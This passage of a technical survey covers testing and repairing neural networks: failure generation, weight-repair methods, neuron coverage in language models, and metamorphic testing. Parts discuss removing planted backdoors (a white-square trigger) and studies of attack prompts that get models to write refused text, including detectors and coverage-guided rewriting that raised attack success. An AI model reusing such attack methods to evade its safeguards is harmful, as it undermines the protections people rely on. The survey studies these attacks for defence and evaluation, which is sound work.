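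Starting from images of the digit 5, DeepHyperion found an average of 7,292 failures in an hour with the boldness and lean map. DLFuzz found 111 and DeepJanus 43. A map of this size has at most 625 cells, so many of the 7,292 must have looked alike. The procedure requires the curves to stay inside the picture but doesn't require the digit to remain a 5, so many small bends could turn it into a 6. People judged that 93% of DeepJanus's valid handwritten digits kept their label, but that figure doesn't apply to a tool that keeps bending its own outputs for an hour.

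In the second test, DeepHyperion generated roads for a driving simulator and counted a failure when the car left its lane. The car should stay in its lane on any road, so changing the road can't change the correct label. Depending on the map, DeepHyperion found 140 to 213 failures on average in ten hours, compared with about five for DeepJanus. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because DeepHyperion did not alter pixels along the gradient. Some bends may be too sharp for any driver, which a tester could check by letting the simulator's autopilot drive the same roads.

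Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculated the share of failures among all inputs generated for a cell. They flagged a cell if this share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 18 failures among 20 inputs are enough because the interval starts at about 70%, but 9 among 10 are not because it starts at about 60%.

A flagged cell suggests what data to collect, such as thin digits that lean to the left, but it doesn't show how often the network misclassifies such digits in ordinary handwriting. DeepHyperion keeps the digits closest to being misclassified and makes new ones from them, so the network misclassifies its inputs more often than it would ordinary handwriting with the same features.

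### Finds that are not adversarial examples

A few results from earlier sections also escape the charge, some more clearly than others:

| Find | How it was confirmed | Origin of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nines labelled as ones in training data (DeepXplore) | The researchers knew which labels they had changed | Planted |
| Calculations that return "not a number" (TensorFuzz) | Running the calculation on the input | Planted in the main experiment, but broken loss functions in public code were real |
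| A 16-bit copy that disagrees with its 32-bit original (TensorFuzz) | Running both on the same image | A real effect of rounding |
| Obstacles that vanish when stray points are added (Apollo) | Baidu's team confirmed the report | Already in the software |
| A simulated car that leaves its lane (DeepHyperion) | The simulator measured its position | A network trained for the study |

None of these confirmations depends on an altered picture keeping its label. The 16-bit copy is the weakest example because its disagreements are probably near-ties, like many adversarial examples. The Apollo result is the strongest because it concerns a real product and the product's makers accepted the result. The researchers found it without using a gradient or a coverage measure.

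## Repairing networks with the failures that testing finds

When a test of the ticket program fails, the programmer can follow the calculation to the line where the total goes wrong. A network has no such line, and many different edits to its weights would correct the same wrong answer. For example, the toy network classifies the altered car picture (0.50, 0.52) as a face, because y is 0.48 − 0.54 = −0.06. Raising the first hidden neuron's output weight from 1 to 1.2 changes y to 0.036, and changing the second neuron's from −1 to −0.8 instead makes it 0.048. Either edit fixes the failure, and the failing picture alone gives a developer no reason to prefer one to the other. But the edits have different effects on a face at (0.50, 0.535) that the network used to get right. The first makes y −0.012, so the picture is still classified as a face, while the second makes y 0.009, so it is classified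 as a car.

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) distinguishes repairs to the training program, to the training data and to the weights. If the training program contains a bug, developers can correct it like any other code. Otherwise they can retrain the network on its failures, which may change every weight, or edit only a few chosen weights.

### What a repair has to report

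*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) measures a repair in three ways. *Efficacy* is the share of the inputs used for the repair that the repaired network gets right. *Generalization* is the gain in accuracy on similar inputs not used for the repair. *Drawdown* is the loss of accuracy on other inputs. Other researchers report the share of failures fixed (*repair rate*) and the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong (*break rate*).

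A repair can have perfect efficacy and still make the network worse. Suppose a developer repairs a network using 100 known failures and fixes all of them. On 10,000 new images, the original network got 9,500 right. The repaired network corrects 60 of the 500 errors but gets 190 (2%) of the 9,500 wrong, so its accuracy on the new images falls from 95% to 93.7%. Even counting the 100 known failures, the repair has gained 160 correct answers and lost 190.

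If e is the original error rate, g the share of unseen errors fixed and b the break rate, accuracy on new images rises only if

g · e > b · (1 − e)

In this example, the break rate b would have to be below 0.63%. For a network that was already 99% accurate, the same g of 12% would require b to be below 0.12%. A developer might still accept a loss of accuracy if the fixed failures were more dangerous than the new ones.

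### Retraining on the failures

Pei and colleagues added 100 images generated by DeepXplore to the 60,000 images used to train three small digit-recognition networks, and retrained each network for five passes through the data. They labelled the new images by majority vote among the networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images.

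This evidence is thin. The added images made up only 0.17% of the training data, and the reported range does not show how much accuracy varies between training runs. The largest gain, 3 points, is also hard to reconcile with the networks' starting accuracy. LeNet-5 already classified 98.96% of the ordinary test images correctly, so it could gain only about one point on them, and a 3-point gain would need a weaker network or harder images. A majority vote also mislabels an image when two of the three networks make the same mistake. The experiment did not include images generated without the coverage term, so it can't show that coverage made the images more useful for training.

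Pavlitskaya and colleagues made that comparison in their person-detection experiment and found no clear benefit from requiring failures to raise coverage, as described in the fuzzing section. Before retraining, the detector's mean average precision, a score for how accurately it finds people, was 43.45% on clean photographs and 28.71% on adversarial ones. Retraining on failures raised these scores to about 55% and 47%. Most of the retrained detectors had lower neuron coverage than the original, although they were more robust.

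The experiment is weaker evidence that the failures themselves caused the improvement. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained the original detector on 10,000 photographs and looked for failures in 5,000 others. They added both the altered photographs and their originals to the training data, so the retrained detectors also learned from more ordinary photographs. All twenty retrained detectors improved by 24% to 28% on clean images, whichever kind of failure they were trained on. Adding the same number of ordinary photographs instead would have shown how much of this improvement came from having more data. Yan and colleagues had found no steady improvement when they retrained image classifiers on inputs chosen for coverage.

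Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that retraining can also take days or weeks, and that the original data may be private or lost. *Fine-tuning*, which continues training on a small set such as the failures, takes less computation but is more likely to make the network lose what it learned before.

### Arachne: searching for new weights

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) presents Arachne, a tool that edits a few of the weights leading into the last layer. To choose them, Arachne runs the failing inputs and gives each weight two scores. The *gradient loss* measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the weight. The *forward impact* is the weight multiplied by the activation it receives, which is its contribution to the output. Arachne first keeps the weights with the highest gradient loss, up to 20 per failing input. From these it selects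 every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. If three weights score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5), it selects the first two and drops the third, because the second beats it on both scores.

Arachne then looks for new values by *particle swarm optimisation*. It tries 100 sets of values at a time and moves each set towards its own best values so far and the best values from any set. A set scores higher for fixing failing inputs and for keeping 200 passing inputs correct. The passing inputs affect the new values but not the choice of weights.

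In the main experiment, Sohn and colleagues deliberately undertrained their networks and gave Arachne five examples of each network's most common confusion. They compared it with retraining on the same five failures and 200 passing inputs. These are the average numbers of answers that changed on 10,000 unseen test images:

| Data and method | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Arachne | 67.0 | 88.8 | −21.8 |
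| Clothing, retraining | 140.8 | 122.1 | +18.7 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), Arachne | 106.2 | 97.8 | +8.4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), retraining | 549.0 | 452.0 | +97.0 |

Arachne's changes were more focused. On CIFAR-10, the repair targeted cats that the network mistook for dogs, and about 90 of the 106 images it corrected were cats. But 51 of the 98 images it newly misclassified were dogs, which means that much of the repair consisted of labelling more animals as cats. Retraining gained more correct answers overall but disturbed many more. It also had an unfair advantage, because Sohn and colleagues stopped it when accuracy on the test set began to fall. They consider Arachne a temporary patch until proper retraining is possible.

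Arachne's reported break rate in these runs was 0.00, although its repairs caused the network to misclassify nearly a hundred unseen CIFAR-10 images that it had previously classified correctly. The researchers had calculated the rate on the same 200 passing inputs that the search was meant to keep correct. A break rate is informative only if it is calculated on inputs that the repair never used.

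The damage can also build up. Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne 20 failures of a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, one after another, and it fixed 15 of them. Accuracy on a separate set of 5,000 images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers.

### CARE: measuring what a neuron causes

CARE, which Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced, considers hidden neurons as well as the last layer. It fixes one neuron's output at a chosen value, runs many sample inputs and averages a measure of the unwanted behaviour. After doing this for every hidden neuron, it selects the 10% with the greatest effect and adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimisation. The search minimises

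(1 − α) · (unwanted behaviour) + α · (1 − accuracy)

so a larger α gives more protection to existing correct answers.

One example is a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its probability of predicting a high income differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men. CARE edited the weights of 13 neurons and reduced the gap to 0.7 points, but accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. Across all the fairness tests, CARE reduced unfairness by 61.9% on average and accuracy by 1.7%, compared with 45.1% and 2.2% for an earlier method.

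CARE also removed *backdoors*, hidden rules planted through poisoned training data. Here, a small white square in the corner of an image made the network give the attacker's chosen answer. The attack's success rate fell from over 98% to under 1%, and any loss of accuracy was less than a percentage point. However, CARE had no access to the real trigger and used a reconstructed one, both to guide the repair and to measure the result on the same test images. Testing the repaired networks with the original white square would have measured generalization better.

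*Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025, a review) argues that fine-tuning and similar methods rely on correlations and therefore often produce fixes that don't generalize. Holding a neuron's output constant shows what the neuron causes. But a neuron that contributes to an unfair prediction may also contribute to correct ones, and CARE's first step does not measure its contribution to correct predictions.

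### Repairs with a guarantee

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method guarantees the right answer for every input the developer names. It turns each requirement into a linear inequality and uses a *linear program*, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest change to the network that satisfies them all.

In the toy network, suppose a developer requires y to be at least 0.01 for the failing car at (0.50, 0.52) and at most −0.01 for the face at (0.50, 0.535). If the two output weights change by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the requirements are

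−0.06 + 0.48Δ₁ + 0.54Δ₂ ≥ 0.01
−0.105 + 0.465Δ₁ + 0.57Δ₂ ≤ −0.01

The smallest total change that satisfies both is Δ₁ = 0 and Δ₂ = 0.13, which changes the second output weight from −1 to −0.87. The network is now guaranteed to classify both pictures correctly. However, a face at (0.50, 0.523), which the network used to classify correctly, now has a y of about 0.002 and is classified as a car. The guarantee does not cover this face because the developer did not specify it.

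Earlier layers are harder to repair because changing a weight there can switch a ReLU neuron on or off, and the output no longer follows the same linear formula. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this with two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on, and the other uses those on-off settings to calculate the output with the edited weights. The output then changes linearly with the edits to any single layer. If the linear program has no solution, no edit to that layer of the doubled network can meet the requirements.

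With ReLU neurons, the method can even cover infinitely many inputs, such as every picture on the line between a clean digit and a foggy copy. The network is linear on each of a finite number of segments of that line, so it is enough to check the ends of each segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit network using 100 such lines. It had been right on 96.5% of clean digits but only 19.5% of foggy ones. The table gives changes in percentage points:

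| Method | Gain on foggy test digits | Loss on clean digits |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, layer 2 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Provable repair, layer 3 | 46.0 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 60.0 | 3.2 |

Fine-tuning with the lower learning rate generalized best, with only slightly more drawdown than the repair of layer 2. But it gave no guarantee for the whole lines, and its results depended heavily on the learning rate. If fewer than about one picture in nineteen is foggy, the network with layer 2 repaired gets more pictures wrong overall than the original.

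After provable repair, a network correctly classified all 752 ImageNet photographs in a set it had mostly got wrong, with a drawdown of 5.3 points. Fine-tuning achieved the same result, but with a drawdown of 13.4 or 15.4 points. The 5.3 figure makes provable repair look slightly better than it is, because Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each layer separately and reported the one with the lowest drawdown. They could not measure generalization, because these images have no common feature.

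The most favourable result for provable repair comes from a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The repair fixed 5,176 of 5,466 unseen violations of a safety rule and broke none of 5,466 correct answers, while fine-tuning fixed 5,250 violations but broke 650 correct answers. The safety rule concerns five input values, but the method can handle only two-dimensional regions in a network of this size, so it guaranteed the rule only on ten flat slices of the input space. Sun and colleagues reported that CARE did 2.2% better than provable repair on three such networks, though it lost slightly more correct answers. They measured this on sampled inputs, and CARE gives no guarantee.

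### Comparing repair methods

Which repair tool performs best can depend on the measure. In tests on digit-recognition networks already defended against attacks, *SpecRepair* (2021) solved all 100 repair tasks, and the repaired networks had a median test accuracy of 96%. A rival method, DL2, solved ten tasks, with a median accuracy of 91.9% for those ten.

Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) compared their tool, *RepTran*, with Arachne on *vision transformers*, image classifiers with the same basic design as large language models. RepTran looks for neurons that are strongly active on the failing images and whose summed covariances with other neurons differ between right and wrong answers. NLC uses the same kind of sum to measure coverage. The repair sets contained only 14 to 56 failing images each, so the estimated covariances among 3,072 neurons must be very rough.

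Across 18 types of misclassification, RepTran fixed an average of 74.7% of the targeted failures and Arachne fixed 17.1%. RepTran broke 1.5% of the classifications that were originally correct, and Arachne broke 0.2%. Even these low break rates can outweigh the repairs, because the 10,000 test images contained only 8 to 42 targeted failures of each type, or about 20 on average. With 20 targeted failures and 8,000 images originally classified correctly, RepTran would fix about 15 images and break about 120, while Arachne would fix three or four and break about 16. These estimates leave out any other errors that the edits happened to correct, but they show why a high repair rate can't establish that a network has improved.

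*NeuRecover* (2022) tries to reduce this damage by using the network's training history and changing only a few weights. According to *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, earlier studies had reduced the number of broken answers, but none had reported a repair that avoided them entirely.

### Repairing language models

The same approach extends to language models, but side effects are harder to measure because these models have so many uses. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) repairs models that write program code. It uses activations and gradients to find "buggy neurons", then updates several of them at once. It defines side effects as unexpected changes in generalization and specificity, and tries to limit them by editing only a few neurons.

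The neurons that matter for an answer may not be the best ones to edit. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) cites earlier evidence that localization scores can poorly predict where an edit will work. In its experiments, one language model repairs another that has a known, planted fault. The evaluation measures how many damaged completions recover, how far the weights end up from the originals, and whether answers to separate questions stay the same.

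In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 AI models as repair agents on 42 networks, 17 of them language models. Each network contained two or three planted bugs that moved, reordered or changed the sign of up to 3% of its weights. The agents had 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times, but could not compute gradients or train it, and nobody told them it had been altered. Their score was *recovery*, the share of the lost performance they restored on hidden test data. If the bugs lower accuracy from 71% to 12% and the repair raises it to 49%, the agent has restored 37 of the 59 lost percentage points, a recovery of 63%.

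OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average recovery, at 80%, and the runner-up reached 49%. Most agents found the bugs but often undid correct edits because the score had not improved yet. This mistake is easy to make on the benchmark because fixing any one bug alone recovers less than 20% of the loss. Some repairs made the networks worse, and Gemini 4 Neon's average recovery was −11.3% on the twelve networks outside language and image classification. Increasing Gemini's time to two hours raised its recovery from 25% to 83% on a subset of nine problems.

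These results show that agents can reverse planted damage, which is easier in one respect than repairing an ordinary failure. Faro and colleagues made every bug exactly reversible, so a perfect repair always existed. An error left over from training may have no repair that leaves everything else intact. Recovery is also measured only on the network's original task, so it would not reflect side effects on anything else a language model can do.

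*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) covers both repairing damaged weights and improving undamaged ones. A model with 27 billion parameters received a copy of itself with one damaged matrix. The largest weight in the damaged rows had grown from 0.071 to 10.1. The model found the matrix by comparing the matrix's largest weight with its typical weight, and limited every weight to 15 times the median size. This capped the random values but did not restore the original ones. It also changed weights in 19 undamaged matrices, but only 0.013% of the weights across all the edited matrices changed. When the model tried to improve its own undamaged weights, it had no such outlier to look for, and most of its edits made it worse. Its final edit, which it found by testing, was a small change to two matrices in one layer and improved the results in every paired test.

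## Neuron coverage in large language models

A large language model is a *transformer*, a network that works on text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its blocks has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which then processes each token separately. The model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text before running again to produce the next.

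A neuron in a small digit classifier has one activation per picture, while a neuron in a transformer has one per token. To apply a condition like out(n, x) > t to a transformer, the tester must therefore decide which values count as neurons and how to combine them over the tokens. Guo and colleagues listed transferring coverage methods to other tasks and models as an open problem.

### Neurons, tokens and pairs

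In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) count the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, and the feed-forward layer's hidden values, as neurons. They leave out the queries, keys and values, the intermediate numbers that attention uses to weight and combine information from different tokens. They average each neuron's activations over all tokens of the input, much as testers of image networks average over positions in a picture.

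Studies differ in which tokens they use to measure neuron coverage. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, mainly use the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed all of it. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, measure coverage as the model generates text. One of their criteria counts a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold at any step, and another requires it to pass at more than r steps.

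Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The neuron is uncovered if the rule uses the average activation, which is 0.36, or the last one, which is 0.1. Two activations exceed the threshold, so the neuron is covered if the rule requires at least one or at least two tokens above it, but not if it requires at least three.

Averaging a neuron's activation over all tokens can hide a strong reaction to one word in a long text. The any-token rule avoids this but favors longer answers, which can only add coverage. It also leaves little room to compare test sets. In the LeCov experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, tests derived from a single category of questions covered 90.8% of the neurons, and tests from all categories covered 99.6%.

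Criteria over pairs of neurons quickly require too much computation as models grow. A layer of 4,096 neurons, the width of that Llama-2 model, has about 8.4 million pairs, whereas all 268 neurons of LeNet-5 form fewer than 36,000. Combinatorial testing requires every on-off combination, so each layer has 34 million targets for pairs and 92 billion for groups of three. Sign-sign coverage also compares inputs in pairs, and 5,000 texts form about 12.5 million pairs. Few of these would be useful, since 4,095 neurons would have to keep the same sign for both texts.

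Ren and colleagues therefore dropped the combinatorial, path, sign-sign and top-k criteria. They kept neuron coverage, KMNC, the two criteria for activations outside the training range, NLC in two versions, and a causal criterion restricted to three layers. Even NLC requires computing a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer.

Zhou and colleagues ruled out criteria based on training ranges because running a language model on all its training data would take too long. Storing the hidden states for just 8,000 prompts had already filled 5.2 terabytes. Ren and colleagues could use these criteria because they fine-tuned each model for a task with a much smaller training set. The resulting ranges describe that task, not the text the model was pretrained on.

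### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of transformer. Encoder-only models such as BERT classify text, decoder-only models such as Llama-2 generate it token by token, and T5 combines the two designs. The tasks were classifying news and film reviews, matching questions, logical inference, translation and summarising. They examined whether coverage responds to errors, to the spread of a test suite and to its balance of classes, and whether it helps in the search for failures.

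The experiment on errors started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added 5,000 altered copies that it misclassified and measured the rise in coverage. For encoder-only models, boundary coverage rose by almost 20 percentage points, which on its own would look like strong evidence that the criterion detects errors.

They then repeated the experiment with 5,000 altered copies that the model still classified correctly. In one of their examples, changing "How" to "Htow" leaves the answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" makes it wrong. These are the rises in percentage points, first for harmless noise and then for errors:

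| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 slices | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

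This comparison is decisive because both additions are the same size, start from the same texts and use similar edits, so the remaining difference is whether the model's answer is wrong. The DeepGauge experiment had no such control. Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32 percentage points in their abstract and 0.28 in their discussion, while the values in their table give about 0.23. Whichever figure is right, noise accounts for roughly 95% of the rise.

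The remaining difference is probably not due to chance, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that could be tested. But it may not come from the errors either. An attack searches for edits that disturb the model, while the noise was random, so the edits that caused wrong answers may simply have disturbed the model more. On the other hand, averaging over every token could have diluted a stronger signal at the altered word. Neuron coverage on decoder-only models is the only result in the table that might be worth examining further, because errors added twice as much coverage as noise did.

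### Spread, classes and the search for failures

To test spread, the researchers replaced the 5,000 texts with altered copies of a small subset, and also built a larger set of such copies. They expected the original texts to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. They report this order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification, but one of the 26 doesn't fit, because NLC's order-dependent version scored the larger set higher (0.481) than T5's original texts (0.479). For translation and summarising, the order held in 18 of 22 configurations.

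These counts understate how well coverage performed. It is debatable whether adding more copies of the same few texts should raise a measure of spread, and several of NLC's failures concern only that step. Between the two suites of equal size, the original texts scored higher in 30 of the 33 classification cases and in all 22 other cases. The three exceptions were ties in neuron coverage at low thresholds, where BERT and T5 were already above 99%.

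The test of class balance used 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For BERT at a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage was 59.0%, 67.5% and 83.0%. This agrees with the earlier results on images, though comparing one class with two provides little evidence about finer imbalances.

The last experiment was a fuzzer that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. From 1,000 seeds, it generated 10,000 texts under each rule for keeping mutants:

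| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

With all three criteria together, the yield rose from 15.89% to 20.45%. This increase of 4.56 percentage points matches the abstract, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of these results. The relative gain is 29%, which would be useful if coverage caused it.

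That is uncertain, because the unguided version seems to have mutated only the original texts, while the guided versions could keep altering texts they had already mutated. The same may have happened in the TensorFuzz experiments. A text that has gone through several rounds of synonym replacement is more likely to change the model's answer, but its meaning is also more likely to have changed. The researchers do not report having people check whether the original labels still applied.

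The results were similar for BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which range from 110 million to 7 billion parameters. But the newest of these models dates from 2023, and the largest is small compared with current ones. Some current models run only part of their network for each token, so an inactive neuron may just belong to a part that did not run for that token. The study also did not cover long, open-ended answers, where the choice of pooling would matter more.

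### Telling attack prompts from ordinary ones

Other studies apply coverage to *attack prompts*, which people write to make a model produce text it should refuse to write. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 attack prompts. Neuron coverage, averaged over the attention layers of four models, grew by 3.2% with the paraphrases and 15.2% with the attack prompts. The number of top-1 patterns grew by 33% in both cases, as happens when almost every prompt has its own pattern.

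The comparison lacks a control set of 500 additional ordinary prompts on new subjects. Attack prompts differ from paraphrases in wording, length and topic, and any of these differences could activate other neurons. Coverage also grew in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, neither of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the growth can't depend on a prompt getting past such training.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, in effect reversed the experiment. They started with suites of harmful requests and added either harmless prompts or successful attack prompts. On two benchmarks, the harmless prompts raised the average of five neuron criteria by 21.6% and 43.3%, while the attack prompts raised it by only 9.6% and 12.9%. In both studies, neuron coverage grew most when the researchers added the kind of prompt that the suite had lacked, so it seems to depend on how much a prompt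 differs from the suite rather than on how dangerous the prompt is.

Zhou and colleagues also built a detector for attack prompts by training a separate classifier on the number of active neurons in each block's attention layer, using 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 attack prompts. Its accuracy averaged 93.6% over three models. On Llama-2, it flagged 97% of the attack prompts in the main test set and 4.4% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 2% of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

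Even if neuron coverage detected attack prompts perfectly, it would not show that a test suite is adequate. A detector classifies one prompt at a time, whereas adequacy depends on what the whole suite leaves untested. Five hundred attack prompts about a single subject could all trigger the detector without testing any other subject. Prompt length might also distinguish attack prompts, but a suite of long prompts would not necessarily be thorough. To show adequacy, researchers would need evidence that suites with higher coverage leave fewer failures for later tests to find.

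A small experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to testing whether coverage is a useful guide. A language model rewrote attack prompts for five rounds, and the researchers chose the next seeds either by coverage or at random. Out of 250 attempts each, the guided version succeeded 92 times and the random version 31 times. However, the guided version already led six to two in the first round, before coverage had selected any seeds, so part of the lead must have another cause.

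### Directions and features instead of neurons

Wei and colleagues replaced neurons with directions in the model's hidden states. They ran 100 harmful requests through a model and used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 64 directions. For a prompt with hidden state h(x), the activation of direction vⱼ is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

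where μ is the average hidden state of the 100 requests. If μ is (1, 1) and a direction is (0.6, 0.8), a prompt at (6, 6) scores 3 + 4 = 7. That exceeds the threshold of 5, so the prompt covers the direction. A prompt at (4, 1) scores 1.8 and does not. Pairs become affordable again, because 64 directions make only 2,016 of them.

Harmless prompts raised the average of the six new criteria by 0.8% and 2.7% on the two benchmarks, and attack prompts raised it by 7.7% and 17.9%. But adding the same number of other harmful requests, not selected for success, raised it by 5.8% and 11.0%. As in the noise experiment, most of the rise came from adding more prompts of the right general kind.

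The direction-based criteria responded to variety. Suites of 100 prompts covering ten categories of harm scored 52% higher on them than suites covering two, while scores on the neuron criteria hardly changed. But the directions depend on the requests used to find them. When Wei and colleagues took those requests from two categories and tested prompts from two others, the score fell by 25%. If a tester overlooks a kind of harm when choosing the 100 requests, the score may therefore do little to reveal that the suite omits it too.

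*Sparse autoencoders* provide units that people can name. They express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, and another language model labels each feature. *Less is Enough* (2026) measures the share of a task's features that a data set activates, and uses this measure to generate varied data rather than to judge tests. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) applies features to existing tests. It compares each feature's total activation on a benchmark with the average across features, so a score of 0.5 means the benchmark activates that feature half as much as average.

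For Llama 3.1, ten common benchmarks together missed 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary. One had the label "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities". A developer can write a test from that label, but not from the fact that a neuron was inactive. Many gaps are harmless, since an arithmetic benchmark needn't mention football, so the researchers used a language model to pick out the relevant gaps.

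Using autoencoder features instead of neurons partly answers the objection that a neuron is not a meaningful unit. A feature for cats is easier to interpret than a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. But the evidence that autoencoders find stable features is mixed. Bohacek and colleagues compared two feature dictionaries and found that they agreed on broad themes but did not match feature by feature. The method also cannot detect features missing from its dictionary. RACC's directions have no labels, and a direction of large variation need not correspond to one concept.

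Better units also don't solve the problem of combinations, such as the red nose in DeepXplore's example. RACC addresses this with pairs of its 64 directions, but a dictionary of 45,000 features would have about a billion pairs.

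## Checking language models without known right answers

Testers can use a feature that no benchmark activates to come up with a question for a language model, but they still have to tell whether the answer is right. A handwritten digit normally has one correct label, while a request to summarise a news story has many good answers. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that people may not agree on which answers are good. Developers who build a product on a ready-made model also tend to have no labelled data for testing it, because they never needed any for training.

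Answers also vary between runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of runs. Two runs will then give one right and one wrong answer 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A tester who rephrased the question between the two runs could blame the new wording for a difference due to chance. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) therefore recommends basing each verdict on repeated runs.

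Repeating a question does not expose mistakes that a model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to individual graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Finally, a program that compares two free-text answers has to decide whether they mean the same thing, and it can get this wrong too.

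### Testing translations

Metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs change when inputs change, was first applied to language in machine translation. According to *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024), Pesu and others were the first to test translation this way. In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019), He, Meister and Su then proposed that sentences differing in one word should have translations with similar grammar. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, but when "tall" replaced "smart", the translation meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

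Their tool replaces one noun or adjective at a time, using a language model to suggest words that fit. It translates every version and counts each type of grammatical relation in each translation. The distance between two translations is the sum of the differences in these counts. If one translation has one subject and two modifiers, and another has two subjects and no modifiers, the distance is |1 − 2| + |2 − 0| = 3. The tool reports versions whose translations differ from the original's translation by more than a threshold distance.

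From 200 sentences in CNN articles, the tool flagged about 92 for Google and 100 for Bing. When He and colleagues inspected the original and the most deviant version of each flagged sentence, they found translation errors in 64 and 70 cases, or about 70%. Comparing the translations letter by letter instead of by grammar gave 55% and 59%, so using grammar helped. It is harder to say how much the tool improves on picking sentences at random, because a flagged sentence counts as a success even if only its original translation is wrong. But when the researchers inspected three versions per sentence, they found 79 errors for Google and 66 for Bing that were absent from the original translations.

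A test that checks whether translations of similar sentences have the same structure can't detect an error that all the translations share. Pinjia He and colleagues describe a zoo whose German website offered children free entry on their birthday. Google Translate left out "on their birthday". If it did so for every version of the sentence, the translations would have the same structure and the test would pass.

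### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) organises tests in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and the columns are three kinds of test. *Minimum functionality tests* are simple examples with known answers. *Invariance tests* change the input in ways that should not affect the answer, and *directional tests* change it in ways that should shift the answer in an expected direction.

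They tried the grid on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate how positive a text is. Changing a place name in a tweet significantly altered Google's rating 20.8% of the time. The three services failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A research model based on BERT failed on 85% of them, although it was 91.5% accurate on benchmark sentences containing negation.

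In a user study, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. One group worked unaided, another got the list of abilities, and a third also got templates for generating examples. These are the averages per person:

| | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
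| Tests that exposed a significant bug | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list alone, without templates. With six people per group, the difference between the last two columns is too small to show that templates helped. The study also provides no evidence for metamorphic relations, because participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, which required them to supply the right answers.

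### The largest study of language models

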